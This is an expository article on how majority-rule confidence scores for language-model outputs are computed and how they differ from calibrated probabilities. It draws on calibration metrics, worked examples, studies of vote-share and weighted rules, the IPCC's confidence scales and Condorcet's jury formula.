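# Deterministic Majority-Rule Confidence Scores for Language-Model Outputs: What They Measure and How They Compare with Calibrated Confidence

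## What it means for a confidence score to be calibrated

A confidence score is a number that indicates how likely an answer is to be correct. Software built on large language models (programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text) often reports one, because the models' wrong answers sound as fluent as their right ones. Some systems calculate the score by counting. For example, a system that has to decide whether a company changed its auditor last year might retrieve six documents and have a language model judge whether each one favours "yes" or "no". If five favour "yes", the system answers "yes" and reports "confidence 0.83", which is five divided by six.

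A score of 0.83 means that five of the six documents, as the model read them, supported the same answer. Most readers will also take it to mean that the answer has an 83% chance of being right, but dividing five by six doesn't establish that. All six documents might copy one press release, or the model might regularly misread this kind of announcement. The documents might also be excellent, in which case five out of six could justify a confidence well above 0.83. To find out how likely such answers are to be right, someone has to collect many answers that scored 0.83 and check how many were correct.

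The same tests apply to majority-rule scores and elicited probabilities. A fixed rule computes a majority-rule score from the number of evidence items (documents, extracted facts, repeated answers) for and against a verdict. An elicited probability comes from the model itself, which either writes a figure such as "80% sure" or assigns probabilities to words, from which a program can extract a confidence figure.

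### Calibration, discrimination and how to measure them

A score is calibrated if, among the answers with confidence *c*, a fraction *c* are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

for every value *c* that the score takes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should turn out right. Discrimination is a separate matter. It is the degree to which correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scores happen to be.

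Evaluators usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the answers into bins by confidence and plot the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated score lies on the diagonal, an overconfident one below it and an underconfident one above. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large dip may come from only a few answers.

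Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

where bin *b* holds *n_b* of the *N* answers. Zero is the best value.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, with *y* = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

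$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it gives twice the modern figure. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by shading their forecasts, and the Brier score has that property because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

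Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of such bets that win. Ties count as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^+ = s^-)$$

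where *s*⁺ is the score of the correct answer and *s*⁻ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is a coin flip. Many write-ups leave out the tie term, which hardly matters for scores with many decimals but matters a great deal for scores computed from small counts, where ties are everywhere.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence score leaves it unchanged but can make calibration much worse. This makes AUROC a natural choice for evaluating counts, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because agreement among repeated answers is a coarse statistic that is not inherently a probability. It also means that a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration, though researchers sometimes present it that way. In *Read Your Own Mind*, for instance, Podolak and Verma (2025) present a column of AUROC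 values as "calibration quality".

### Twenty outputs

Suppose a system has produced 20 outputs and someone has checked them all. Ten have a confidence of 0.8, and five of those are correct. The other ten have a confidence of 0.6, and six of those are correct. Altogether, 11 of the 20 are correct, an accuracy of 0.55.

The ECE here uses one bin for each confidence value. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.3 in the 0.8 bin and zero in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half the outputs, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

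For the Brier score, a correct output at 0.8 adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the ten outputs at 0.8 add 5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64 = 3.4. The ten at 0.6 add 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.4. Dividing the total of 5.8 by the 20 outputs gives a Brier score of 0.29.

AUROC compares each of the 11 correct outputs with each of the nine wrong ones, which makes 99 pairs. The correct output has the higher score in 20 pairs (five correct at 0.8 against four wrong at 0.6), the wrong one has the higher score in 30, and 49 are ties. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is (20 + 24.5) / 99, or about 0.45, which is below 0.5 because outputs with the lower score are slightly more likely to be correct.

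If every output instead receives a score of 0.55, the single bin has an accuracy of 0.55, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is (11 × 0.45² + 9 × 0.55²) / 20 = 0.2475, and every pair is tied.

| Score on the same 20 outputs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Always 0.55 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.50 |

The constant does better on all three measures, which mostly shows how bad the original score is. The constant is also perfectly calibrated, but it gives all 20 outputs the same score, so it can't help anyone decide which ones to double-check.

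A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where the two Brier scores come from. In the form that Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out, the score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and despite its name a large value is bad. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it rewards a score for separating easy cases from hard ones. Uncertainty is a(1 − a) for an overall accuracy *a*, and no choice of score can change it. In the example:

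$$0.045 - 0.0025 + 0.2475 = 0.29$$

The constant has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.2475. Siegert calls a forecast useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. The two-group forecast has a resolution of 0.0025, far below its reliability term of 0.045. Relabelling the 0.8 group as 0.5 would remove the whole reliability error, but the Brier score would fall only to 0.245, slightly better than the constant's. The two groups barely differ in accuracy, so no relabelling could improve much on the constant.

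Real scores behave like this too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several confidence signals on the same 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Confidence that the models stated in words had a lower ECE than a score based on consensus in their behaviour, but it was less informative. Its ECE was low because it stayed close to the overall accuracy, never rising above 0.50 after recalibration in nine of ten experimental cells. The consensus score had an ECE of about 0.07, twice the resolution of the stated confidence, and the lowest Brier score (0.1465, compared with about 0.20 for a constant confidence of 0.28).

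Which of two methods ranks higher can also depend on the measure. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 500 school mathematics problems. A score based on the model's word probabilities had an ECE of 0.104 and an AUROC of 0.838. Combining those probabilities with agreement among sampled answers improved the ECE to 0.081 but lowered the AUROC to 0.786. The ECE difference is small for 500 problems, so the reversal may partly be noise.

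Even a well-calibrated confidence score can be poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones, and using such a score to filter out errors also removes many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that is wrong 25% of the time can reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, but this also withholds 52% of its correct answers.

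### Calibrated on which cases?

Calibration is a property of a group of answers. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic system that assigns certain patients a 70% chance of having a disease. If the system is calibrated, about 70% of those patients have the disease, but calibration doesn't help identify which ones.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) stress in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration is a property of a score on a particular distribution of cases, and that a score can be calibrated on a benchmark while being far off on parts of it. Suppose that ten of the 20 outputs given the constant score of 0.55 concern tax law, with three correct, and ten concern geography, with eight correct. The ECE is still zero over all 20 outputs, but it is 0.25 within each subject, and the system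 is badly overconfident for a user who asks only about tax law.

Calibration can therefore disappear when the cases change, even if the system stays the same. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured this on models that choose among options supplied by the calling program and return a probability for each. For one commercial model, Jev, he set a confidence threshold on English requests so that at least 95% of the decisions above it would be correct. He then applied the threshold to 51 other locales (a locale is a language as used in a particular region), and accuracy above it stayed at 95% or higher in eight of them. Ordinary typing errors were also enough to push accuracy below a target that had been met on clean text. These targets failed on new cases even though average accuracy above one threshold is a weaker requirement than calibration at every value.

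Establishing whether a score is calibrated requires labelled outcomes, meaning a set of outputs with their confidences and a judgement of whether each was correct. Studying the formula behind the score is not enough. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that most benchmarks already supply both the outputs with confidences and the judgements. But they found no calibration results in the public reports for nine major model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To check the auditor system in the opening example, someone would have to look up the true answer for a few hundred companies.

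The word "deterministic" can mislead here, because a reproducible score is not necessarily calibrated. A fixed counting rule has the advantage that the same verdicts always produce the same score, so an outsider can recompute it and see where it came from. But a rule that returned 0.99 for every input would be just as reproducible, however often the outputs were wrong. The score for a document can also change between runs, since a language model may give different verdicts on the same document.

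Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, describe a system from the network company Cisco that diagnoses Wi-Fi faults from recordings of network traffic. They had good reason to distrust the model's stated confidence, which was exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases. So they computed a deterministic score from the validity of the cited evidence, the agreement between repeated runs and the agreement of a second model. This score varied much more, from 0.075 to 0.625, but it hardly predicted correctness, with an AUROC of 0.55 for diagnoses chosen by majority vote and 0.41 for the full system's final diagnoses.

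The figure of 0.41 rests on only four errors in 100 cases, so it deserves little weight. The gap between the average score of 0.29 and the 96% accuracy of the final diagnoses is harder to dismiss. Every score in the evaluation fell below 0.70, the paper's threshold for accepting a diagnosis without human review. Henry and colleagues conclude that the score indicates how ambiguous a recording is, which may well be worth knowing but isn't the probability that the diagnosis is right.

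### How far to trust a measured ECE

The ECE depends on how the outputs are binned. Suppose ten outputs have a confidence of 0.8 and five are right, while ten others have a confidence of 0.6 and nine are right. If each group has its own bin, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.3 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.3. If all 20 outputs share one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero.

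In practice, the choice of bins usually has a milder effect. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the ECE of the same set of confidences ranges from 0.133 to 0.156 under five binning rules, but the three methods being compared keep the same order throughout. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) finds that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a large multiple-choice test changes by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. The model's stated confidences cluster at a few round numbers such as 95 and 100, so moving a bin's edge slightly can put many answers in a different bin.

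Small samples cause more trouble, because chance alone produces gaps and ECE counts every gap as error. If a perfectly calibrated score gives ten outputs 0.8 and ten outputs 0.6, its expected ECE on those 20 outputs is about 0.11, so the 0.15 in the worked example is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it appears. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues ran a similar check in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They simulated a million samples of 200 cases from a perfectly calibrated image classifier, and the standard 15-bin ECE systematically showed substantial error. Bins with equal numbers of cases produced less bias than bins of equal width.

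Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that, for scores that can take any value in a range, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the true calibration error at any sample size without further assumptions about the data. The proof doesn't apply to a count over six documents, where the winning share can only be 0.67, 0.83 or 1, ties aside. An evaluator can check each of these values separately, without bins, but the results are still subject to ordinary sampling error. If 83 of 100 checked answers at 0.83 are correct, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and reducing it to three takes around 600 checked answers at that score.

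## How a majority rule turns evidence items into a score

Suppose the search in the auditor example had also returned a seventh document, an article about the company's new products that didn't mention auditors. Five documents then support the claim that the company changed its auditor, one refutes it and one does neither. If the program counts only the documents that support or refute the claim, the confidence is still 5/6, or 0.83. If it counts every document it retrieved, the confidence is 5/7, or 0.71. Both calculations are correct, but whoever writes the program has to choose a denominator, and people who see only the score can't tell which one was used.

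### From seven documents to one number

The procedure has six steps:

1. Select the evidence items, for example the seven documents that a search program ranks highest.
2. Assign each item a verdict. Here, a language model reads each document and answers "supports", "refutes" or "silent".
3. Keep the silent items in the count or drop them.
4. Count the items for each verdict.
5. Choose the verdict with the most items, breaking any tie.
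6. Output a number, or convert it into a band such as high, medium or low.

The same seven verdicts always give the same confidence, because the remaining steps are arithmetic. Selecting and reading the documents is less stable. A language model often writes the search query, and a different query can retrieve different documents. The model's readings can also vary between runs, and with so few items, one changed reading has a large effect. If the model decides that one of the five supporting documents refutes the claim, the confidence drops from 0.83 to 0.67.

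A deterministic program can still get the verdicts wrong. Wang, Foulds and colleagues (2025) give an example from their logs in *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification*. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a research abstract showed that the claim "Human activities may cause climate change" was false. One response began with "Yes" but explained that the claim was not necessarily false. Another began with "No" and explained that the claim was not false. Both responses supported the claim, but the program that sorted them checked only for "Yes" or "No", so it would record opposite verdicts every time. A score based on a five-to-one tally may therefore come from six responses that all agree, and a reader could not tell this from the score.

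A majority rule also needs a way to handle ties. If three documents support the claim and three refute it, the program can give no verdict, use the verdict of the most recent document, or pick one at random. If the programmer doesn't specify a tie-breaking rule, the order of the verdicts in the code can decide the answer, because standard functions for finding the largest of several numbers often return the first of the tied values.

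A tie-break can also bring the model's own confidence back into a procedure meant to exclude it, as in the Wi-Fi diagnosis system that Henry and colleagues built. Before taking a majority vote across runs, the system chooses the best diagnosis from each run. It ranks the candidates by the type of verdict, the number of evidence items that contribute to it, and then the number of key pieces of network traffic cited. If two candidates are still tied, it picks the one with the higher stated confidence. Since the model usually states the same confidence, this may often fail to break the tie.

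Sorting scores into bands also requires choosing cutoffs. If "high" starts at 0.8 and "medium" at 0.6, the seven documents give high confidence when the one that doesn't address the claim is excluded and medium confidence when it is included.

### Silent items

If one document out of seven neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the score changes only moderately. The effect is much larger when most of the items are neutral. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) reports a test where this happened, using 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. Each claim came with a source text that supported it, contradicted it or did not contain enough evidence. A search program picked the five most relevant sentences from the text, and a small language model separately estimated the probabilities that each sentence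 supported the claim, contradicted it or was neutral.

The program weighted these probabilities by the relevance of each sentence and added them up, which gave a total *S* for support and another for contradiction. Then it calculated a share:

$$P_{\text{support}} = \frac{S_{\text{support}}}{S_{\text{support}} + S_{\text{contradict}}}$$

This is a vote share in which each sentence can split its vote. Support or contradiction became the verdict if its share reached 0.52. Since the two shares add up to one, the program could answer "not enough evidence" only when both were between 0.48 and 0.52. The neutral probability did not affect the verdict, however large it was.

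Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues deliberately left out the neutral probability. If it were counted, one sentence that clearly supports a claim could be outweighed by four about something else, and the program would wrongly report too little evidence. That concern is reasonable, but the program made the opposite error very often. Of the 1,025 claims with too little evidence, it mislabelled 978, marking 447 as supported and 531 as contradicted. In 61.5% of these errors, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral.

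For one such claim, the neutral share was 97%. The remaining 3% split into roughly 1.7% for the claim and 1.3% against it, which gave a support share of 0.551 and the verdict "supported". For another claim, which the text did support, the neutral share was 96% and the support share was 0.517, so the program returned "not enough evidence". Both verdicts were wrong, and both depended on a tiny difference between two small percentages.

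If the denominator had included the neutral probability and the threshold had stayed the same, the program would have been right about the roughly 600 claims that were more than 90% neutral, because neither side could have exceeded 0.1. It would also have missed claims that rest on a single good sentence. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues don't report how many such claims there were, so we don't know which denominator is better for this benchmark. The model may also be bad at clinical text, since all the claims with too little evidence came from a clinical dataset.

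The way they chose the rule probably hid the problem. They compared three ways of combining the sentences on 166 other claims, all of which were either supported or contradicted. "Not enough evidence" was therefore always a wrong answer, so a rule could not do worse by almost never giving it.

A program can avoid some of this by reporting the number of silent items beside the share, or by returning no answer when too few items favour any verdict. But silent items also differ in how much evidence they provide. An article about new products probably wouldn't mention the auditor even if the company had changed it. If the company had to report any change of auditor in a filing, and the filing mentioned none, that would be good evidence that there was no change.

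### Share, margin, entropy and gap

The vote share is the number of items for the winning verdict divided by the number of items counted. *Mirror-Consistency* (2024), which compares five confidence metrics for repeated answers from a model, describes it as the most common. The margin is the number of items for the winning verdict minus the number against it. In the running example, the margin is 5 − 1 = 4, whether or not the silent document is counted.

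Some systems use the gap between the two leading verdicts, which is the share of the first minus the share of the second. Others use entropy, a measure of how evenly the items are spread over the verdicts. If a fraction *p_v* of the items favours verdict *v* and there are *k* possible verdicts, a score based on entropy is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log k}, \qquad H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

It equals 1 when all the items agree and 0 when they are spread evenly. The table compares the four measures on tallies with two verdicts and no silent items.

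| Items for and against | Share | Margin | Gap | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 0.83 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 50 and 10 | 0.83 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 12 and 8 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The share doesn't depend on the number of items. A single supporting document gets a perfect score, and 60 documents get the same score as six if they split in the same proportion. The margin doesn't show how much opposition there is, so 12 against 8 gets the same score as 5 against 1. Under the simplest assumptions about independent items, the margin is still enough to determine the probability.

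With only two verdicts, the share, gap and entropy scores rank any set of outputs in the same order and therefore have the same AUROC. This is because the gap is twice the share minus one, and the entropy score rises whenever the share does. Their calibration differs, however. A tally of five to one gives a share of 0.83, a gap of 0.67 and an entropy score of 0.35, and at most one of these can be the right probability.

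The measures capture different features of a split when there are more than two different verdicts. Suppose a model answers a question ten times. If five answers agree, the share is 0.5 whether the other five all differ or four of them agree on a rival answer. The gap is 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. But the gap leaves out everything below second place, so it is also 0.1 for a split of 4, 3 and 3. The entropy score uses the whole split, but it is hard to explain to a user because it isn't a fraction of anything.

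Some rules subtract strengths instead of counts. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes two for cases in which one argument supports a claim and another opposes it. With a supporting strength of 0.8 and an opposing strength of 0.5, the simpler rule takes the difference, 0.3. The other multiplies 0.8 by 1 − 0.5 and gets 0.4. If the strengths are probabilities and the arguments are independent, 0.4 is the probability that the supporting argument holds and the opposing one fails. The difference has no such interpretation, although it also looks like a probability.

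### A weighted rule with a threshold

Counting items gives a vague remark as much weight as a detailed statement. Many systems therefore weight each item, add up the weights for each verdict, and accept a verdict when its sum reaches a fixed threshold. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) documents a rule of this kind that ran on a company's operational data and explains what is wrong with it.

The system has to work out why a case ended as it did, choosing from a fixed list of reasons. A language model reads up to 25 sources per case, one at a time, though it also sees some earlier sources or summaries of them as context. For each source, it names at most one reason or answers that the evidence is insufficient. The weight of the answer depends on the length of the source and on whether the model gave a rationale grounded in the text:

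| Source and answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Any source, insufficient evidence | 0 |
| Short source, any reason except unresponsiveness | 0 |
| Short source, unresponsiveness | 0.3 |
| Long source, reason without a grounded rationale | 0.3 |
| Long source, reason with a grounded rationale | 1.0 |

The system outputs a reason when the weights of its evidence add up to at least 1.0. One long source with a rationale is enough, but answers weighted 0.3 reach the threshold only when at least four of them agree. If two reasons tie, the system picks the one with the latest source, and if they are still tied, it shows both. It drops unresponsiveness, a fairly generic reason, whenever another reason passes the threshold. If no reason passes, the system gives no answer, except in one version, which uses the most frequent reason among past cases with a similar number of sources. Wu's team set the weights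 and the threshold by hand.

Opposing items never reduce a sum under this rule. For example, it could be applied to the auditor question with five long documents that support the claim without a grounded rationale and one that refutes it with a rationale. The supporting documents would add up to 1.5 and the refuting one to 1.0, so both verdicts would pass.

Wu calls the main defect "count-scale drift". Suppose the model finds a certain reason in 90% of the sources when that reason applies, and in 20% when it doesn't. The sum of the weights is the same whether the model finds the reason in two of three sources or two of six. But it misses the reason once in the first case and four times in the second. If the reason applied, a model that finds it 90% of the time would rarely miss it in four of six sources.

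Wu uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence can be added on that scale. Each source that names the reason adds log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.50, and each source that doesn't adds log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.08. If the reason applies to 20% of all cases, the starting point is −1.39. With three sources, the total is −0.46, a probability of 0.39. With six, it is −6.69, a probability of about 0.001.

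A fixed threshold on the sum therefore represents weaker evidence as the number of sources grows. The drift is faster when the model reads more reliably, because its failure to find something is then more informative. There is no drift if every case has the same number of sources, and it may not arise when a search program chooses the documents, because a document the program never retrieved hasn't been checked for anything.

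The hand-set weights cause a second problem. The vote ranks cases in the same order as the probability only if each weight is proportional to the difference in log-odds between a source that names the reason and one that doesn't. Wu calculates this difference for three illustrative levels of reliability and gets 0.82, 2.20 and 5.89. Weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0 are in a sensible order, but they treat the first two levels alike when the second should count 2.7 times as much. Changing the threshold doesn't correct this, and neither does adding a bonus for reasons that several sources name. Wu proves that, with equal weights, such a bonus has the same effect as changing the threshold.

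To repair the rule, Wu replaces the weights with the log-odds terms, estimated from labelled cases for each level of reliability. The program adds these terms to the starting log-odds, discounts sources that share an origin, and applies the threshold to the resulting probability. The rule can no longer be written down without data, because the two error rates have to come from labelled cases.

The derivation of the repair is sound if its assumptions hold, but Wu didn't deploy the repair, and every experiment in the paper that combines sources uses the old hand-weighted vote. Neither the repair's effect nor the practical damage from the defect has been measured. Wu predicts that the system's answers should become less precise as the number of sources rises, and notes that the existing logs would be enough to check this, but hasn't done so. The paper does compare ways of reading the sources,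 but on only 33 cases. On the measure that averages performance over cases, reading the sources one at a time, with the fallback on past cases, tied with giving the model all of them at once.

### A weighted share over opposite questions

Wang and colleagues' system, CIBER, checks a scientific claim against one research abstract at a time by applying a majority rule to a model's repeated answers. Some of its questions, or probes, ask whether the claim is true according to the abstract, and others ask whether it is false. Each group includes paraphrases. In the experiments, the model answered every probe ten times, and a program sorted the answers into "support", "refute" and "neutral".

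A "yes" to the question whether the claim is false counts against the claim, so CIBER reverses the verdicts from the second group. It then calculates a weighted share for each verdict *v*:

$$W_v = \alpha\,P(v \mid \text{"true" probes}) + (1 - \alpha)\,P(v \mid \text{"false" probes})$$

Here *P* is the fraction of answers in the group that favour *v*, and *α* sets the relative influence of the two groups. The verdict with the largest *W* wins, and its *W* is the confidence score. Neutral answers stay in the denominator and can win, unlike in the study by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues.

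For example, suppose 80% of the answers to the "true" probes support the claim, 10% refute it and 10% are neutral. After the reversal, the answers to the "false" probes are 50% support, 40% refute and 10% neutral. With *α* = 0.7, the score for support is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. With *α* = 0.3, it is 0.59, even though the model's answers are the same. Wang and colleagues chose *α* by trying a range of values and keeping the best. They describe the method as unsupervised, but finding the best value normally requires labelled answers.

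Wang and colleagues tested the system on four sets of 60 abstracts about climate change and about vaccines and autism. With GPT-3.5, the weighted share picked the right verdict 66% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary method of retrieving a document and asking once. With GPT-4, the figures were 64% and 56%. When used alone, the "false" probes did much worse than the "true" ones (45% versus 65% accuracy with GPT-3.5). They suspect this was caused by the program that sorted the answers, which also recorded "Yes" and "No" as opposite verdicts in the climate example.

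Wang and colleagues also tried two more elaborate formulas on the same answers, one based on entropy and one on a theory of combining evidence. With GPT-3.5, all three formulas had an accuracy between 66% and 67%. Their confidence scores agreed much less well, with a correlation of 0.72 for the closest pair. So the choice of formula hardly affected which verdict won, but it did affect the score. Wang and colleagues report only how often the verdicts were right and never compare the scores with the outcomes, so it remains open which score is the best guide to correctness.

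### Support within the selected items

CIBER's test data show that its score measures agreement among answers about what a text says, even when the text is false. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 invent some of the abstracts so that each question had abstracts on both sides, including some that report a link between vaccines and autism. The correct verdict for those abstracts is "support", because that is what the text says. If every answer were "support", CIBER would report a confidence of 1.0 and be right about the abstract, although vaccines don't cause autism.

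A majority-rule score measures only support for a claim among the selected items. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how the items were chosen, how accurate they are and how independent they are of one another, none of which the tally records.

Dividing vote counts by their total makes the scores look more like probabilities than they are, because any set of counts can be made to add up to one. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains how a computer classified an image by choosing among rules written by experts, such as the combination of features that identifies a kind of bee. The confidence in a rule is its share of the total support for all the rules. Mirhaji and colleagues warn that these shares aren't probabilities based on the same evidence, because the system scores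 each rule only on the features that the rule mentions.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "confidence." *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) distinguishes the probability of a statement from the trust placed in a piece of evidence for it. If an unreliable source repeats something a person already has good reason to believe, the statement is still very probable, but the source deserves little confidence.

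One of Richardson's examples is the theory of evidence that Glenn Shafer published in 1976, in which support for a claim and support for its opposite don't have to add up to one. If each of the seven documents carries one seventh of the total, the claim has support of 5/7 and its opposite has 1/7. The silent document's seventh stays uncommitted. The theory also defines the plausibility of a claim as one minus the support for its opposite, which is 6/7 here. Support and plausibility form a range from 0.71 to 0.86, and its width is the silent document's share. A single vote share doesn't show this width, because the silent document affects only whether the denominator is six or seven.

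### How the IPCC separates confidence from likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, formally distinguishes confidence from likelihood. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) define a scale for each. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high", depends on the evidence for a finding and the degree of agreement, and "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Likelihood expresses a probability. For example, "likely" means 66–100% and "very unlikely" means 0–10%.

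A vote share corresponds roughly to agreement, which is one of two inputs to the IPCC's confidence levels. The other is the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, which Mastrandrea and colleagues consider most robust when it comes from several independent lines of high-quality work. Six documents that copy one press release would show high agreement but limited evidence, yet a vote share counts them as six out of six. The IPCC also has no formula for turning evidence and agreement into confidence. Its guidance note allows different confidence levels for the same combination, so the result depends on the authors' judgement, and an outsider can't recompute it as they could a majority-rule score.

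The guidance also applies to ties. "About as likely as not" means a probability of 33–66%, and under the note, authors should not use the phrase when they lack knowledge. A program makes this mistake if it reports 0.5 both for a tie of 30 documents against 30 and for a search that found nothing. Authors may give a probability when they have grounds for one, such as a statistical analysis or a formal survey of experts, but according to the note, confidence in such a finding should be high or very high.

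Some IPCC authors confuse the two scales, as readers might. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts working on IPCC reports in 2018. Most said they were familiar with the guidance. Consistent with that guidance, they assigned higher confidence to findings described as having more evidence or more agreement, and evidence had somewhat more influence.

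The survey then asked the experts for the range of probabilities that best represented phrases such as "likely" with "high confidence". Under the guidance, "likely" has the same range at every confidence level. But when the phrase came with "medium confidence", the experts gave wider ranges and moved both ends towards 50%.

| Phrase | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
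| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

It isn't unreasonable to be more cautious about a probability when the evidence behind it is weaker, but the experts were then combining two judgements that the guidance keeps separate. Kause and colleagues also cite interviews in which some IPCC authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgement about how good a likelihood estimate was. The guidance may be partly responsible. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that the differences between the guidance's scales remain unclear.

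These specialists had written instructions, which users of a majority-rule score rarely have. A program can help those users by reporting the tally itself, such as "Five documents support this, one refutes it and one doesn't mention it." This is longer than a score but much harder to mistake for a probability.

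## What probability a vote count supports when the items are independent

Suppose five documents support a claim and one opposes it. To calculate the probability that the claim is true, a reader has to know how often such documents are right. With that figure and a few assumptions, the reader can use a formula that the French mathematician Condorcet worked out for juries in 1785.

### Condorcet's formula

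The formula rests on three assumptions:

- There are two possible verdicts, and one of them is true.
- Every item favours the true verdict with the same probability *p*, the item accuracy. It is above one half and is the same whichever verdict is true.
- The items are independent given the truth. For someone who already knew the true answer, one document's verdict would give no further clue to another's.

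The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that it is often implausible for language models acting as judges, because they share training data, prompts and failure modes.

Let *h* items favour "yes" and *k* favour "no". If the true answer is "yes", then *h* items are right and *k* are wrong, and this pattern has probability p^h(1 − p)^k. If the true answer is "no", the same pattern has probability (1 − p)^h p^k. By Bayes's theorem, the odds of "yes" after seeing the items equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities. (Odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4.) The ratio simplifies, which gives

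$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{tally})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{tally})} = \frac{r}{1-r}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-k}$$

where *r* is the prior, the probability of "yes" before anyone looks at the items.

The exponent is the margin, so each item against the verdict cancels one item for it. The formula doesn't include the share or the total number of items. Condorcet's version assumed an even prior, and List (2004) derived the general version in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. He compares two juries with equally accurate members. In the first, all 12 jurors vote "guilty", and in the second, 507 vote "guilty" and 493 vote "innocent". The shares are 100% and 50.7%, but the margins are 12 and 14, so the second verdict is more likely to be right. With an item accuracy of 0.6 and an even prior, the probabilities are 0.992 and 0.997.

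In the auditor example, five documents against one is a margin of 4. With an even prior and an item accuracy of 0.7, the odds of "yes" are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30, and the probability is 0.97. Ten documents against two would give the same vote share, 0.83, but twice the margin.

| Item accuracy | Probability at 5 and 1 | Probability at 10 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
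| 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

An even prior may be wrong for this question, since most companies probably keep their auditor in any given year. If the prior is 0.2, a vote of five to one for "yes" gives a probability of 0.88 at an item accuracy of 0.7. At an accuracy of 0.55 it gives only 0.36, so "no" is the more likely answer even though five of the six documents support "yes".

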